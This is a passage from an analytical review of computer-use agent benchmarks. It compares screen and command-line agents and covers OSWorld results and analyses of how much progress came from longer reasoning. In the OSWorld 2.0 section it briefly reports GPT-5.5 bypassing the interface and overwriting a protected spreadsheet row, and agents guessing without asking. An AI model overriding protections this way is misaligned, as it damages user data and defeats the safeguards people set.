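Few of these failures occurred because the agent didn't know the procedure. For 176 tasks, Zhou and colleagues added step-by-step instructions that named the menus and buttons. Average time fell by 21%, but the success rate rose only from 59.7% to 60.2%, or one more task. The instructions saved the agent from searching, but it still had to carry out a long series of clicks without leaving an error uncorrected.

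### Permission to write scripts

In ordinary use, a command-line agent that lacks a command can write a short script. Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026) allowed this in *OpenComputer*, the benchmark from which Zhou and colleagues adapted their tasks. Their command-line agent was Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code harness, with the CLI-Anything commands, a terminal and Python. They compared it with screen agents on 343 tasks in 14 programs.

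| Agent | Tasks solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, screen | 75.2% | 288 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, screen | 73.0% | 622 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, command line | 67.2% | 141 s |

Sonnet still did better with the screen, but by only 6 points, compared with 24 under the stricter rules. If the two sets of runs were independent, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 6 points about one time in ten. Scripts probably account for much of the narrowing, since they let the agent work around missing commands. Wei and colleagues had also removed the programs they considered unsuitable for a terminal, which helped narrow the gap.

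The command-line agent was also more than four times as fast as the same model using the screen. Under the later comparison's stricter rules, using the command line cut Sonnet's time by only 15%. A script can replace dozens of rounds of taking a screenshot and clicking. However, Sonnet's screen runs took two and a half times as long in OpenComputer as in the later comparison, so the experiments differed in more than whether agents could write scripts.

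The screen agent's success rate is 6 points higher, but it takes eight minutes longer per task. The command-line agent is a good first choice if a program can check the result, since the screen agent can retry the tasks that fail. The screen agent's higher success rate may be worth the extra time when nobody will check the work.

### Tasks chosen to suit commands

On phones, the advantage can shift to command-line agents. In *Beyond the GUI Paradigm*, Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) controlled Android phones through a developer tool that accepts typed commands. A screen agent needed seven steps to delete a particular video, including opening the file manager, finding the folder, searching and confirming. A command-line agent listed the folder, deleted the file and listed the folder again.

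The group first used two standard benchmarks, AndroidWorld and MobileWorld. Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code solved 71.8% of the AndroidWorld tasks and 51.9% of the MobileWorld tasks from the command line. The best screen agent the group could run itself, GUI-Owl-1.5-32B, solved 69.3% and 43.2%. Developers of other screen agents have reported up to 77.6% on AndroidWorld.

Gu and colleagues then built a suite of 45 tasks poorly suited to touchscreens, such as deleting every file of one type, finding the three largest categories of spending this month, or checking whether anyone sent a text during yesterday's meetings. The command-line agents solved between 61% and 69% of these tasks, and the screen agents between 22% and 33%. On tasks that combined several apps, no screen agent solved more than 11%.

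Much of this large gap comes from how the tasks were selected. The researchers chose tasks that favoured commands and confirmed that commands could solve all 45. Reviewers rated the tasks' realism, but nobody measured how often phone users make such requests. One agent's results show how much the choice of tasks matters. GPT-5.3 Codex in a simple harness called Terminus-2 scored 60.7% on the new suite, nearly twice the best screen agent's score. On AndroidWorld and MobileWorld, it scored 63.2% and 36.2%, which is 6 to 7 points below the same screen agent.

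Two other differences favoured the command-line agents. Those agents mostly ran on large commercial models, while the screen agents ran on open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Gu and colleagues attribute the advantage to the interface, but they did not test a commercial model on the screen side, so their results don't show how much of the advantage came from the model. On MobileWorld, the command-line agents could also query the databases and run commands on the servers behind the simulated apps. A real shopping or messaging company would not give a customer's agent that access.

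The study does give a useful estimate of how many tasks commands can't complete. With several attempts and feedback from the verifiers, the group found command-line solutions for 103 of the 116 AndroidWorld tasks and 101 of the 117 MobileWorld tasks. Most of the other 29 involved copying text from a photographed receipt, drawing by hand, taking pictures or recording sound, and a few needed information that the apps displayed only in their own windows. About one task in eight on these benchmarks therefore needed the graphical interface, although benchmarks designed around phone screens may not be typical of phone use.

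### Agents that can use both

An agent can use both interfaces in one task. For example, it can find an item on the screen, process a hundred files with a command, and return to the screen to check the result. In *CUA-Universe*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested what this adds by giving six models 244 OSWorld tasks, once with the screen alone and once with commands as well. The last column gives the net change in tasks solved.

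| Model | Screen only | Screen and commands | Extra tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 66.8% | 68.0% | 3 |
| Seed2.1 Pro | 55.7% | 59.0% | 8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 53.7% | 54.5% | 2 |
| EvoCUA-8B | 40.6% | 43.3% | 7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.7% | 24.6% | 7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B after training on mixed use | 23.4% | 40.2% | 41 |

The gain of 41 tasks came from one small model, which the group had trained on about 4,900 successful runs in which Kimi K2.5 combined clicks and commands. The training barely changed the model's score with the screen alone, so the model had mainly learned to use the commands. EvoCUA-8B, a model of similar size trained to operate computers, already scored 40.6% with the screen alone. Commands can therefore make up for weak screen skills, but they add few successes for a model that already operates the screen well, at least on a benchmark designed for screens.

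The new skill also transferred poorly to unfamiliar software. Half of the 16 programs in the training data came from OSWorld. When Shi and colleagues trained the model only on the other eight, its scores on Chrome, the image editor GIMP and three LibreOffice programs differed from the untrained model's by −2 to +4 points. Training on all 16 raised the scores on those five programs by 4 to 17 points. A company whose staff use the same few programs every day could accept that limitation.

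For strong models, the clearer benefit is speed. On the tasks that GPT-5.5 solved both with and without commands, it needed about a third fewer steps with them. *CoAct-1* (2026), which describes another agent that mixes code with clicks, reports an average of 10.15 steps per OSWorld task, compared with 15 for leading screen agents. But over all 244 tasks, including the failures, GPT-5.5 averaged more steps with commands available (19.0) than without them (14.7).

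Shi and colleagues also wrote 160 tasks that were supposed to require both the screen and the command line. GPT-5.5 got the highest average score from a judge model, 0.77 out of 1, using only commands. Either many of the tasks did not need the screen, or the judge was too lenient about visual details.

### Closing the gap between clicking and typing

Early screen agents did much worse when they could work only through the screen. In *Programming with Pixels*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) gave general-purpose agents 15 kinds of software-engineering task inside the code editor VS Code. Agents that could only look, click and type averaged 22.9%. When the same agents could also edit files and run terminal commands directly, their average rose to 50.7%, and they often came close to specialised coding agents.

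The researchers attribute this difference to poor visual grounding and a failure to use the editor's tools, some of which would have made the tasks trivial. Lack of access cannot explain it, because VS Code has a built-in terminal and the agents could do anything in the editor that a person can do with a mouse and keyboard. The models knew enough programming to solve many more of the problems but did not operate the editor well enough to do so.

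Aggarwal and Welleck (November 2026) report a much smaller penalty. They built software for four kinds of task: finding a place in a simulated building, finding one with help from a guide who answers questions, marking objects in a three-dimensional scan, and marking objects in a video. Google's Gemini Flash models performed the same operations through either on-screen buttons or text commands. With the screen, the models scored 1.3 and 1.4 points higher on two of the tasks and 1.2 and 4.0 points lower on the other two.

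This is the cleanest comparison of clicking with typing, because both agents had the same model, inputs and available operations. Neither could fail because a command was missing. But the researchers designed the software for these tasks and put the necessary controls in plain view, while office programs hide many of theirs in menus and dialogs. Moving through a simulated building also offers few chances to change hundreds of items at once, which is what makes commands so efficient.

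Aggarwal and Welleck believe that the gap is closing more generally. They write that it narrowed across generations of Claude models in their earlier work, and that in *ApprenticeBench* (2026), from the company NeoCognition, the strongest agents did at least as well through the screen as through text interfaces. Their November paper gives no figures for either finding. Their claim is plausible, since grounding has improved so much, but these citations alone don't show how fast the gap is closing or on which kinds of software.

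### How much the harness matters

Experiments that change the interface usually change the harness too. Codex and Claude Code are products refined for typed commands, while the screen agents in these experiments ran in other software. Some of the measured gaps may therefore come from the harness rather than the interface.

Gu and colleagues' data indicate the size of this effect. Using only typed commands on AndroidWorld, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 69.5% in a minimal harness called mini-swe-agent, 67.5% in Claude Code and 58.9% in Terminus-2. That spread of almost 11 points is larger than the gap between Sonnet's screen and command-line scores in OpenComputer. Four simple tools for searching, reading, writing and querying files raised GPT-5.3 Codex's score by 12 to 14 points, partly by preventing mistakes with quotation marks, but hardly raised the scores of stronger models.

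On ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover, GPT-6 Astra reportedly scored 99.9% in OpenAI's own harness and 62.7% in a neutral one. If these unconfirmed figures are right, changing the harness changed the model's score by 37 points, more than switching between screen and commands did in any of Zhou and colleagues' same-model comparisons.

### Access more than skill

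These experiments disagree mostly because the researchers allowed the command-line agent to do different things and chose different tasks. With an incomplete set of commands and no scripts, it does much worse than the screen agent. With scripts it does nearly as well, and on bulk operations it does much better. When both interfaces offer the same operations, a recent model does about equally well with either.

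This last result is the best evidence on whether the screen adds skill, and suggests that it does not. A model that can plan a task with text commands can carry out much the same plan with a mouse. Improvements in screen agents since 2024 have largely removed the penalty for using a screen, which cut the agents' scores in *Programming with Pixels* by more than half. The spread among screen agents in Zhou and colleagues' experiment suggests that removing this penalty depended on the model itself. On the same tasks with the same controls, Qwen3.5-27B solved 19% and GPT-5.4 solved 59%.

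The screen does add access to software that nobody has equipped with suitable commands. Developers have already designed menus, default values and warnings for human users, and a screen agent can use these immediately. Writing the missing commands, as Codex did, can often replace this access, but somebody has to build and test them for each program. That work is worthwhile mainly for programs an agent uses frequently.

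These experiments probably underestimate the value of screen access, because they can compare the two kinds of agent only on programs that also run from commands. Wei and colleagues had to leave out 19 of their 33 programs, and with them 657 of their 1,000 tasks. Using the screen, GPT-5.4 solved 68.3% of the whole benchmark and 75.2% of the tasks in the comparison, which implies that it solved about 65% of those left out. The set of programs that can run from commands can grow, and Zhou and colleagues soon found command sets for at least four beyond the original 14. But that was possible because anyone could install the software and write commands for it. An agent working on another company's website, or on an old program that it sees only through a remote connection, may have no alternative to the screen.

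## Benchmark records of computer use since 2024

Matched experiments compare screen use with command-line use at a single point in time, using models from one or two generations. Benchmark records cover a longer period. The main one for screen agents comes from OSWorld, which the XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong released in April 2024. This record is better evidence of how much screen agents have improved than of what caused the improvement.

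### From 12% to 86%

An OSWorld task gives the agent a written request and a virtual machine running Ubuntu, a version of Linux, often with a program already open. In one task, a presentation is open and the request is "Make a duplicate of the last two slides for me, please." When the agent stops, a script checks the state of the machine and gives a pass or a fail, regardless of the steps the agent took. Evaluators normally use 361 tasks. About 8% of them are impossible, and the agent passes those only by saying so. Most of the others are short, and people took a median of two minutes per task.

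In 2024 the best model completed 12.24% of the tasks in OSWorld, while people completed 72.36%. The XLANG Lab released a corrected version, OSWorld-Verified, in July 2025. *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results kept by the agent developer Yutori, lists Claude Sonnet 4 at 43.9% in July 2025, Sonnet 4.5 at 62.9% in October 2025, and Sonnet 4.6 at 72.1% in March 2026. *OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the paper on the benchmark's successor, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 83.5% by June 2026. R&D World (2026) collected developers' own figures from the same period, including 78.7% for GPT-5.5 and 85.0% for Claude Fable 5.

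In the official test of August 2026, Fable 5 scored 86.0%, the highest result for a model working through the screen without a separate tool for running code. An agent from the company Intelligence Indeed, which can also run code, scored 90.2%. Both scores are above the human figure, but that figure comes from the original tasks, while the models attempted corrected versions.

### How much of the rise came from using the screen

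Epoch AI audited the tasks when the best scores were still just under 70%. About 15% needed only a terminal, such as shutting down a frozen word processor from the command line. In another 30%, an agent could replace much of the clicking with commands and Python scripts. To fill each blank cell in a spreadsheet with the value above it, for example, the agent only has to find out which file is open, and a script can do the rest. This fits the finding in *Towards Universal Digital Agents* that coding agents solve many OSWorld tasks from the command line. Excluding agents with code tools doesn't fully remove the problem, because Epoch AI saw Claude Sonnet 4, which had no such tool, download a Python spreadsheet package.

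But better scripting can't explain the whole rise. Even if Fable 5 passed every task in these two groups, which make up 45% of the benchmark, it must also have passed about three quarters of the remaining, screen-dependent tasks to reach 86%. Even if the best model of 2024 earned all of its 12.24% on screen-dependent tasks, it passed only 22% of them. The gap is very large, though the comparison is rough because Epoch AI classified a later version of the tasks than the 2024 model attempted.

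Changes to the benchmark are harder to allow for. The July 2025 release altered most of the instructions and scoring scripts, and by the time of the audit the XLANG Lab had changed another 10% of the instructions. When a correction makes an impossible task possible, scores can rise even if the models haven't improved. In addition, 10% of tasks depend on live websites, so they can become harder or stop working if the sites change. One requires the agent to find a hotel on TripAdvisor and relies on the exact structure of the site's pages.

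Epoch AI also found serious errors in about 10% of the tasks. One script checks a calculation against a wrong answer, and another requires a car rental to start and end at noon, which the request does not mention. Some errors make a task too easy. In one task, the user wants a spreadsheet zoomed out from 260%, and the script accepts any reduction, even to an impractical 10%. With this many faulty tasks, scores of 86% to 90% are probably near the practical ceiling, and a difference of a few points between leading agents means little.

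### What held back the agents of 2025

Some systems in the official results ran with several different step limits. Comparing these runs helps to distinguish problems of planning, seeing and running out of time. The table gives success rates on OSWorld-Verified.

| System | 15 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 alone | 9.1% | 17.2% | 23.0% |
| o3 with Jedi-7B | 42.4% | 50.6% | 51.0% |
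| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.1% | 35.8% | 35.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31.2% | 43.9% | 41.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.9% | 58.1% | 62.9% |

OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did badly by itself, but its score more than doubled when Jedi-7B, a small model trained for visual grounding, located the items on the screen. When runs were limited to 15 steps, Jedi-7B's help more than quadrupled the score. So o3 could already plan well enough to complete half of the benchmark's tasks, but it could not reliably carry out its plans with a mouse, a problem that longer thinking would have done little to fix.

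Of the three Claude models, only Sonnet 4.5 gained from the second 50 steps. Most of these figures come from single runs, so the small declines for the older two are probably due to chance. Sonnet 4.5's gain of almost five points is more likely to be real, which would mean that, unlike its predecessors, it could make use of a longer run.

A model did not have to be large to score well. In April 2026 the French firm H Company reached 80.4% with Holo3-35B-A3B, a specialised model with 35 billion parameters, of which it uses about 3 billion for each token. The general-purpose Kimi K2.6 scored 73.1% in the same month. Targeted training can evidently make up for a good deal of general ability on short tasks.

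### Workflows that take people more than an hour

By then OSWorld-Verified no longer separated the leading models well. Alibaba's Qwen 3.7-Plus scored 73.3% on it, slightly more than Claude Sonnet 4.6. On OSWorld 2.0, released in June 2026, Qwen completed 2.8% of the tasks and Sonnet 8.3%.

The new benchmark consists of 108 workflows that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, or 48 times as long as the original tasks. In one, the agent has to claim travel expenses through a company's old portal. It reads a guide to find the right account codes, takes the amounts from receipts, checks them against email and bank records, and looks up the employee's details in an earlier claim. While it is working, an email arrives that changes the claim. The agent can clear up one inconsistency only by asking the user, who is played by a model with a fixed set of facts. The researchers host the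 email service, the bank and 29 other websites themselves, which avoids the problems of live pages.

Tasks have an average of 27 checkpoints each. An agent's partial score is the weighted share of checkpoints it passes, and full completion requires passing all of them. Programs check most of the results, and a model judges the rest, which account for 11.5% of the total score. The table shows June results for five of the models, each at its highest tested reasoning effort and with a limit of 500 steps. The first three could send several commands in one step. The last column is the average cost of an attempt divided by the share of tasks completed.

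| Model | Full completion | Partial score | Output tokens per task | Cost per attempt | Cost per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | 224,000 | $72 | $351 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | 150,000 | $34 | $185 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | 37,000 | $26 | $196 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% | 186,000 | $22 | $269 |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% | 71,000 | $2 | $52 |

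If the 27 checkpoints were independent, an agent would have to pass about 94% of them to complete a fifth of the tasks. Opus 4.8 completed that many with a partial score of 55%, which means its errors clustered heavily. It finished some workflows and did very badly on others.

Task length was one reason. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model in that comparison completed more than 10% of the tasks that take 137 to 163 minutes, or any that take longer. But length does not explain everything, because only 11% of the tasks that take a person under half an hour were also easy for the agents. In one booking task, a pop-up window keeps moving, so its close button is somewhere else by the time the agent clicks.

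Yuan and colleagues concluded from the agents' runs that basic clicking and coding were seldom the main difficulty. Agents forgot constraints such as a required file format, guessed when they should have asked, and submitted work without checking it. In a purchasing task, chat messages changed the budget and the permitted vendors partway through, and the agent failed to revise its earlier decisions. Recovering from mistakes and repairing them took up less than 7% of every model's activity. This suggests that agents rarely went back to fix their work, but it does not measure the share of errors they repaired, which is needed to calculate long-task success.

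OSWorld 2.0 also measures more than screen control. Code, program interfaces and files accounted for 78% of GPT-5.5's activity, while Opus 4.7 divided its effort about equally between these and the screen. Across the two models, agents bypassed the visible interface in about a third of the tasks. This could save work, but in the purchasing task GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying code and overwrote a protected row. Opus 4.7 left that row alone but overlooked an approval in another program.

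### Scores of 62% to 73%

Within weeks of the release, developers were reporting scores of 62% to 73%. According to Steel.dev, a site that tracks benchmark results, these were partial scores, so they are not directly comparable with the 20.6%. The scores included 62.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 66.1% for Claude Fable 5, 66.9% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, 70.6% for Claude Opus 5, 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 73.0% for Sai, an agent from the company Simular. Full completion was much lower where developers also published it, at 32% for Muse Spark and 28% for Sai.

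Developers caused some of the confusion. In its system card for Opus 5, Anthropic called the model's 70.57% a "first-attempt success rate", which most readers would take to mean finished tasks. In the later system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported the two measures separately, giving Opus 5 a partial score of 75.4% and a completion rate of 39.6%. Opus 5's partial score rose by almost five points because the XLANG Lab released new task files in August and Anthropic made further fixes to the setup and grading.

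Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) noted on 3 September that the official leaderboard had not changed since 25 June. Snorkel AI, which helped develop the benchmark, has a newer leaderboard on its *OSWorld 2.0* page. In early December, Opus 5 led that leaderboard with 44.3% full completion and a partial score of 77.7%, followed by Muse Spark 1.3 with 39.3% and 69.6%. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 were not on it. Anthropic reported 41.7% full completion and a partial score of 77.9% for Fable 5.1, averaged over five runs.

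The best agents therefore complete a little over 40% of these workflows, about twice as many as in June. Part of that increase comes from changes to the tasks, and the exact figures are uncertain. Meta's own test of Muse Spark 1.3 gave a completion rate seven percentage points lower than Snorkel AI's leaderboard. The leading score of 44.33% also cannot come from a single run of all 108 tasks. It would match 43 successes in 97 tasks, so some tasks may be missing.

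### More thinking and more steps

OSWorld 2.0 provides the most direct evidence on longer thinking and screen control together, because the evaluators ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 at two reasoning effort settings under three step limits. The table gives the model's results from Snorkel AI, with the cost of each full run converted into a cost per task.

| Effort | Step limit | Partial score | Full completion | Cost per task |
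|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 150 | 14.2% | 4.6% | $3.80 |
| Maximum | 150 | 20.0% | 4.6% | $7.40 |
| Medium | 300 | 29.4% | 8.3% | $9.20 |
| Maximum | 300 | 35.8% | 6.5% | $15.90 |
| Medium | 500 | 33.9% | 9.3% | $14.40 |
| Maximum | 500 | 41.5% | 8.3% | $22.30 |

Maximum effort added 6 to 8 points to the partial score at every step limit. It did not increase the number of completed tasks, and the small drops of one or two tasks out of 108 could easily be chance. Raising the limit from 150 to 500 steps added about 20 points at either effort setting and brought four or five more completed tasks. At similar prices, though, raising effort and raising the step limit worked about equally well. Maximum effort with 300 steps gave 35.8% for $15.90, and medium effort with 500 steps gave 33.9% for $14.40.

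GPT-5.5 levelled off much earlier. It completed 13% of the tasks at all three limits, and its partial score rose only from 46.7% to 49.5%. Its cost and scores were the same at 300 and 500 steps, so almost all of its runs had apparently ended by step 300. Like the models in AISI's experiments, it stopped before using its budget. Claude Opus 4.7, limited to one command per step, was still improving, and its partial score rose from 39.8% at 300 steps to 49.1% at 500.

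Yuan and colleagues estimate that beyond GPT-5.5's 13% full completion rate, each extra percentage point takes about 25,000 to 30,000 more output tokens per task. GPT-5.5 used about 37,000 tokens to reach 13%. But the estimate compares GPT-5.5 with two Claude models, which were trained differently and had different working habits. It therefore shows how many more tokens buyers would have had to use in June to get a better result, but is much weaker evidence of what any one model gains from thinking longer.

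Opus 5 allows a cleaner comparison because Snorkel AI lists it at five effort settings. Each setting has two entries, which Snorkel AI does not explain. They may come from different releases of the tasks. In the table, series A contains the entry with the lower partial score at each setting, and series B contains the other.

| Effort | Partial, series A | Partial, series B | Full, series A | Full, series B |
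|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 54.9% | 59.1% | 22.3% | 18.8% |
| Medium | 60.5% | 64.9% | 25.3% | 33.0% |
| High | 63.8% | 68.9% | 29.0% | 36.9% |
| Extra high | 67.7% | 73.1% | 30.2% | 33.3% |
| Maximum | 68.3% | 77.7% | 31.4% | 44.3% |

Here more thinking did lead to more finished work. From low to maximum effort, full completion rose by 9 points in one series and by 26 in the other. The gains had nearly stopped by extra-high effort in series A but not in series B, so it is unclear where Opus 5 levels off. The leaderboard doesn't list the tokens or cost of these runs, so nobody can calculate from it what the extra completions cost.

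At low effort, Opus 5 completed about as many tasks as Opus 4.8 had at maximum effort, and its partial score was at least as high. The new task files may have helped, but if most of the difference is real, one generation of model development improved results as much as the full range of effort settings. Opus 5 also completed more tasks at higher effort, which Sonnet 4.6 had not, as one would expect if longer thinking helps better models more. Anthropic hasn't published enough about the models' training to rule out other explanations.

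### How long the agents take

Even a successful agent may be too slow to be useful. For OSWorld-Human, an annotated version of the OSWorld benchmark, Abhyankar and colleagues counted the fewest clicks, text entries and keyboard commands that each task requires, in an analysis that Epoch AI cites. The median was six, and only 12% of tasks needed more than 20. Agents have averaged about 30 steps on the same benchmark. Many of those steps are probably avoidable, though agents don't necessarily take five times as many as they need, because a few long tasks can raise an average much more than a median.

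Each step also adds a fixed delay. In the OSWorld 2.0 experiments, the harness waited three seconds after every action. Opus 4.7 averaged 318 actions when it sent them one at a time, which added 16 minutes of waiting. Sending several commands per step cut Opus 4.8's average number of steps from 191 to 103, and its completion rate rose from 18.5% to 20.6%.

Newer models are faster as well as better. OpenAI simulated how long its models would take on the OSWorld 2.0 tasks that work without internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol needed about 75 minutes per task for a partial score of 65.7%, and GPT-6 Astra about 40 minutes for 72.6%. The median for a skilled person on the full benchmark is about 96 minutes. Astra is therefore probably quicker than most people, but when it only partly finishes a task, such as an expense claim, someone still has to find out what is wrong with it.

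### Several attempts at the same task

An agent can also attempt a task several times and submit the best result. Simular's Agent S3, which can use both the screen and code, did this on OSWorld-Verified in October 2025. With GPT-5 it averaged 62.6% over ten runs. Choosing among ten attempts at each task raised the score to 69.9%, which removed about a fifth of the failures for roughly ten times the computation. In December a version with Claude Opus 4.5 scored 66.0% with one attempt and 72.6% with ten attempts that also used GPT-5. Some of this second gain may come from using two models.

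These gains exceed the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of 1.5 points for GPT-5. But in March 2026 Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.1% with a single attempt and no code tool, almost the same as the ten-attempt record set three months earlier.

Parallel attempts are also harder to arrange for computer use than for mathematics. Each attempt needs its own copy of the machine in the same starting state, and discarded attempts must have no lasting effects. This is easy to set up when an agent edits a spreadsheet on a virtual machine, but it doesn't work on a live account, where ten attempts at an expense claim could submit it ten times.

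## Trend analyses of how much progress came from longer thinking

Analysts cannot separate the causes of improvement using OSWorld results alone, so they have turned to data on many models and benchmarks. The gain comes partly from better pre-training, partly from reinforcement learning that improves answers of the same length, and partly from the longer answers that this training makes useful.

### When progress sped up

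Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method. Each model m gets a capability C_m, and each benchmark b gets a difficulty D_b and a steepness α_b. A fitting procedure then chooses the values that bring the predicted scores

$$\text{score}_{m,b} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

as close as possible to the real ones. This makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test. The units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and equal steps on the index are not equal steps in score. If the steepness is 1 in the formula's own units, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, a model one unit higher scores 73%, and one two units higher scores 88%.

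On this index, Epoch AI finds that the best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for the best models without reasoning. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* instead looks for a single break in the trend of all leading models and finds one in April 2024, when the pace rose by 90%. METR's time horizons show a 40% acceleration in October 2024.

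The April date is a problem because OpenAI did not release its first reasoning models until September. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* raises this objection and adds that several models without a chain of thought are on the faster trend.

The early date could partly come from the way the lines were fitted. Suppose progress ran at 6 points a year, jumped in September 2024 and then ran at 14. If the two fitted lines have to meet, the fit can't show a jump, so it puts the break earlier instead. The slopes differ by 8 points a year, so a jump of just over 3 points would move the apparent break back five months, to April. A jump of that size is plausible, because o1-mini, the first reasoning model on the index, scored 6.6 points more than any earlier model.

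But Epoch AI's figures show that progress among models without reasoning had also sped up. Their top score rose only 0.3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, then 11.1 points in the year to GPT-4.5. The early scores are uncertain by several points, and some of the later models may have learned from the output of reasoning models, as DeepSeek-V3 did. Still, the average of 6 points a year combines a slow first year with a fast second one, so comparing it with 14 probably overstates what reasoning added.

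In April 2026, Epoch AI tested the acceleration more carefully. It fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability, using only data up to a certain date, and checked how well each curve predicted the following six months. For the index, METR's time horizons and a combined mathematics score, a pair of straight lines described the data best overall, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, a set of unusual programming tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration, although Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data to compare with. WeirdML gives models five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning has not targeted.

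The measures that accelerated mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. They may also share a flaw, because researchers design benchmarks around what current models can almost do.

### What reasoning was worth in training compute

Comparing a reasoning model with the model it was developed from avoids having to date the change. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, from August 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg made this comparison by estimating a compute-equivalent gain. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the benchmark scores of OpenAI's GPT models against their pre-training compute. They then found the point on the curve that matched o1's score and divided the compute at that point by the compute used for GPT-4o. On GPQA Diamond, the result was about 9, although the reasoning training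 probably added less than 20% to the compute used.

Across the model pairs and the three benchmarks with enough data, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10. That may be more than the transformer contributed, at least on these tests. One version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained four times as much on practice AIME problems as on GPQA Diamond. Reasoning models improved very little on creative writing or on guessing where a photograph was taken, though only about a tenth of the benchmarks that Ho and Berg examined showed no improvement.

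Claude 3.7 Sonnet was especially useful for separating the effects of training and thinking time because it could run with or without extended thinking. Using Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the baseline, Ho and Berg attributed the gain without extended thinking to training and the further gain with it to thinking time. Each accounted for roughly half of the total, and because the gains multiply, an even split of a tenfold gain means a factor of about 3.2 from each.

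The estimate depends on pairing the right models, and in 2025 the pairing was a guess. Losses that companies published in late 2026 make most of the pairs look reasonable. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), which summarises Kaplan's article, lists losses and scores on Anthropic's own capability index.

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | Almost the same for all three | 130 |
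| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

Equal losses make a large hidden improvement in pre-training unlikely, though they do not prove that two models share a base. GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest attempt at scaling up pre-training, scored 10 points more than GPT-4o with a better base model and no long chain of thought. By comparison, o1 gained 15.5 points with no measurable change in loss.

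### Ord's two distances

Toby Ord, a philosopher who works on AI safety, thought that Ho and Berg had given training too much credit, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as much as its predecessor even without extended thinking. In October 2025 he used the same data to compare the models at equal output length.

His charts plot a benchmark score against the average number of tokens per answer, on a logarithmic scale. The results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet at different thinking budgets fall close to a straight line that rises to the right. Its assumed starting model, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is a single point at the left, slightly below the line. Ord measures the vertical distance from that point up to the line, which is the gain from training at the same number of tokens. He then measures how far the line climbs from there to the longest answers. If B is the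 starting model's score, t₀ its usual number of tokens, L(t) the height of the line at t tokens and t₁ the largest number tested, then

$$L(t_1) - B = \underbrace{[L(t_0) - B]}_{\text{same length}} + \underbrace{[L(t_1) - L(t_0)]}_{\text{longer thinking}}$$

| Benchmark | Gain at the same length | Gain from longer thinking | Share from longer thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (hard competition problems) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
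| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Practice AIME problems | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On the MATH problems, the longer answers used up to 30 times as many tokens, so each tenfold increase brought about 19 points.

Ord's analysis differs from Ho and Berg's mostly because they divide the gain at different points. If answers without extended thinking are two to three times as long as the old ones, they already include between a fifth and a third of the gain along Ord's line, or 6 to 9 points. Counting those points as training raises training's share of the gain on the MATH problems from 18% to between 34% and 44%, which is not far from half. The two analyses also use different units, since Ho and Berg divide a multiple of compute and Ord divides percentage points.

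Ord's calculation assumes that the trend stays linear down to the length of the starting model's answers. A score can't go below 0% or above 100%, so the true curve must bend somewhere. Ord also tried S-shaped curves and still found that longer thinking contributed more. The calculation uses one pair of models from one company and only three benchmarks, all with answers that a program can check.

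More fundamentally, any division of credit between the training and the extra tokens is probably partly a convention, because the 28-point gain along the line seems to have needed both. Nobody measured how well Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have done with 30 times as many tokens, but an ordinary model given that much room would probably have stopped early or repeated itself. Ord does not claim that either the training or the tokens would have produced the gain alone. He treats training as what makes longer answers worth writing, and his division shows how much of the gain users must pay for each time they use the model.

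### Why it matters who pays

Suppose that reasoning training costs a developer $100 million and users give the finished model ten billion tasks. The training then adds one cent to the cost of each task, and this share shrinks as people use the model more. If the model must also think 30 times as long, raising the cost of a task from one cent to 30, the extra thinking adds $2.9 billion in total. That extra 29 cents per task does not shrink with more use. The formula for a model's lifetime compute likewise counts training once and thinking for every task.

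Ord's line is straight on a logarithmic scale, so each further gain of the same size multiplies the price by the same factor. If progress depended on moving along lines like this, the best models would soon cost more than the people whose work they do, and developers would have to find gains elsewhere.

#### Greenblatt's reply

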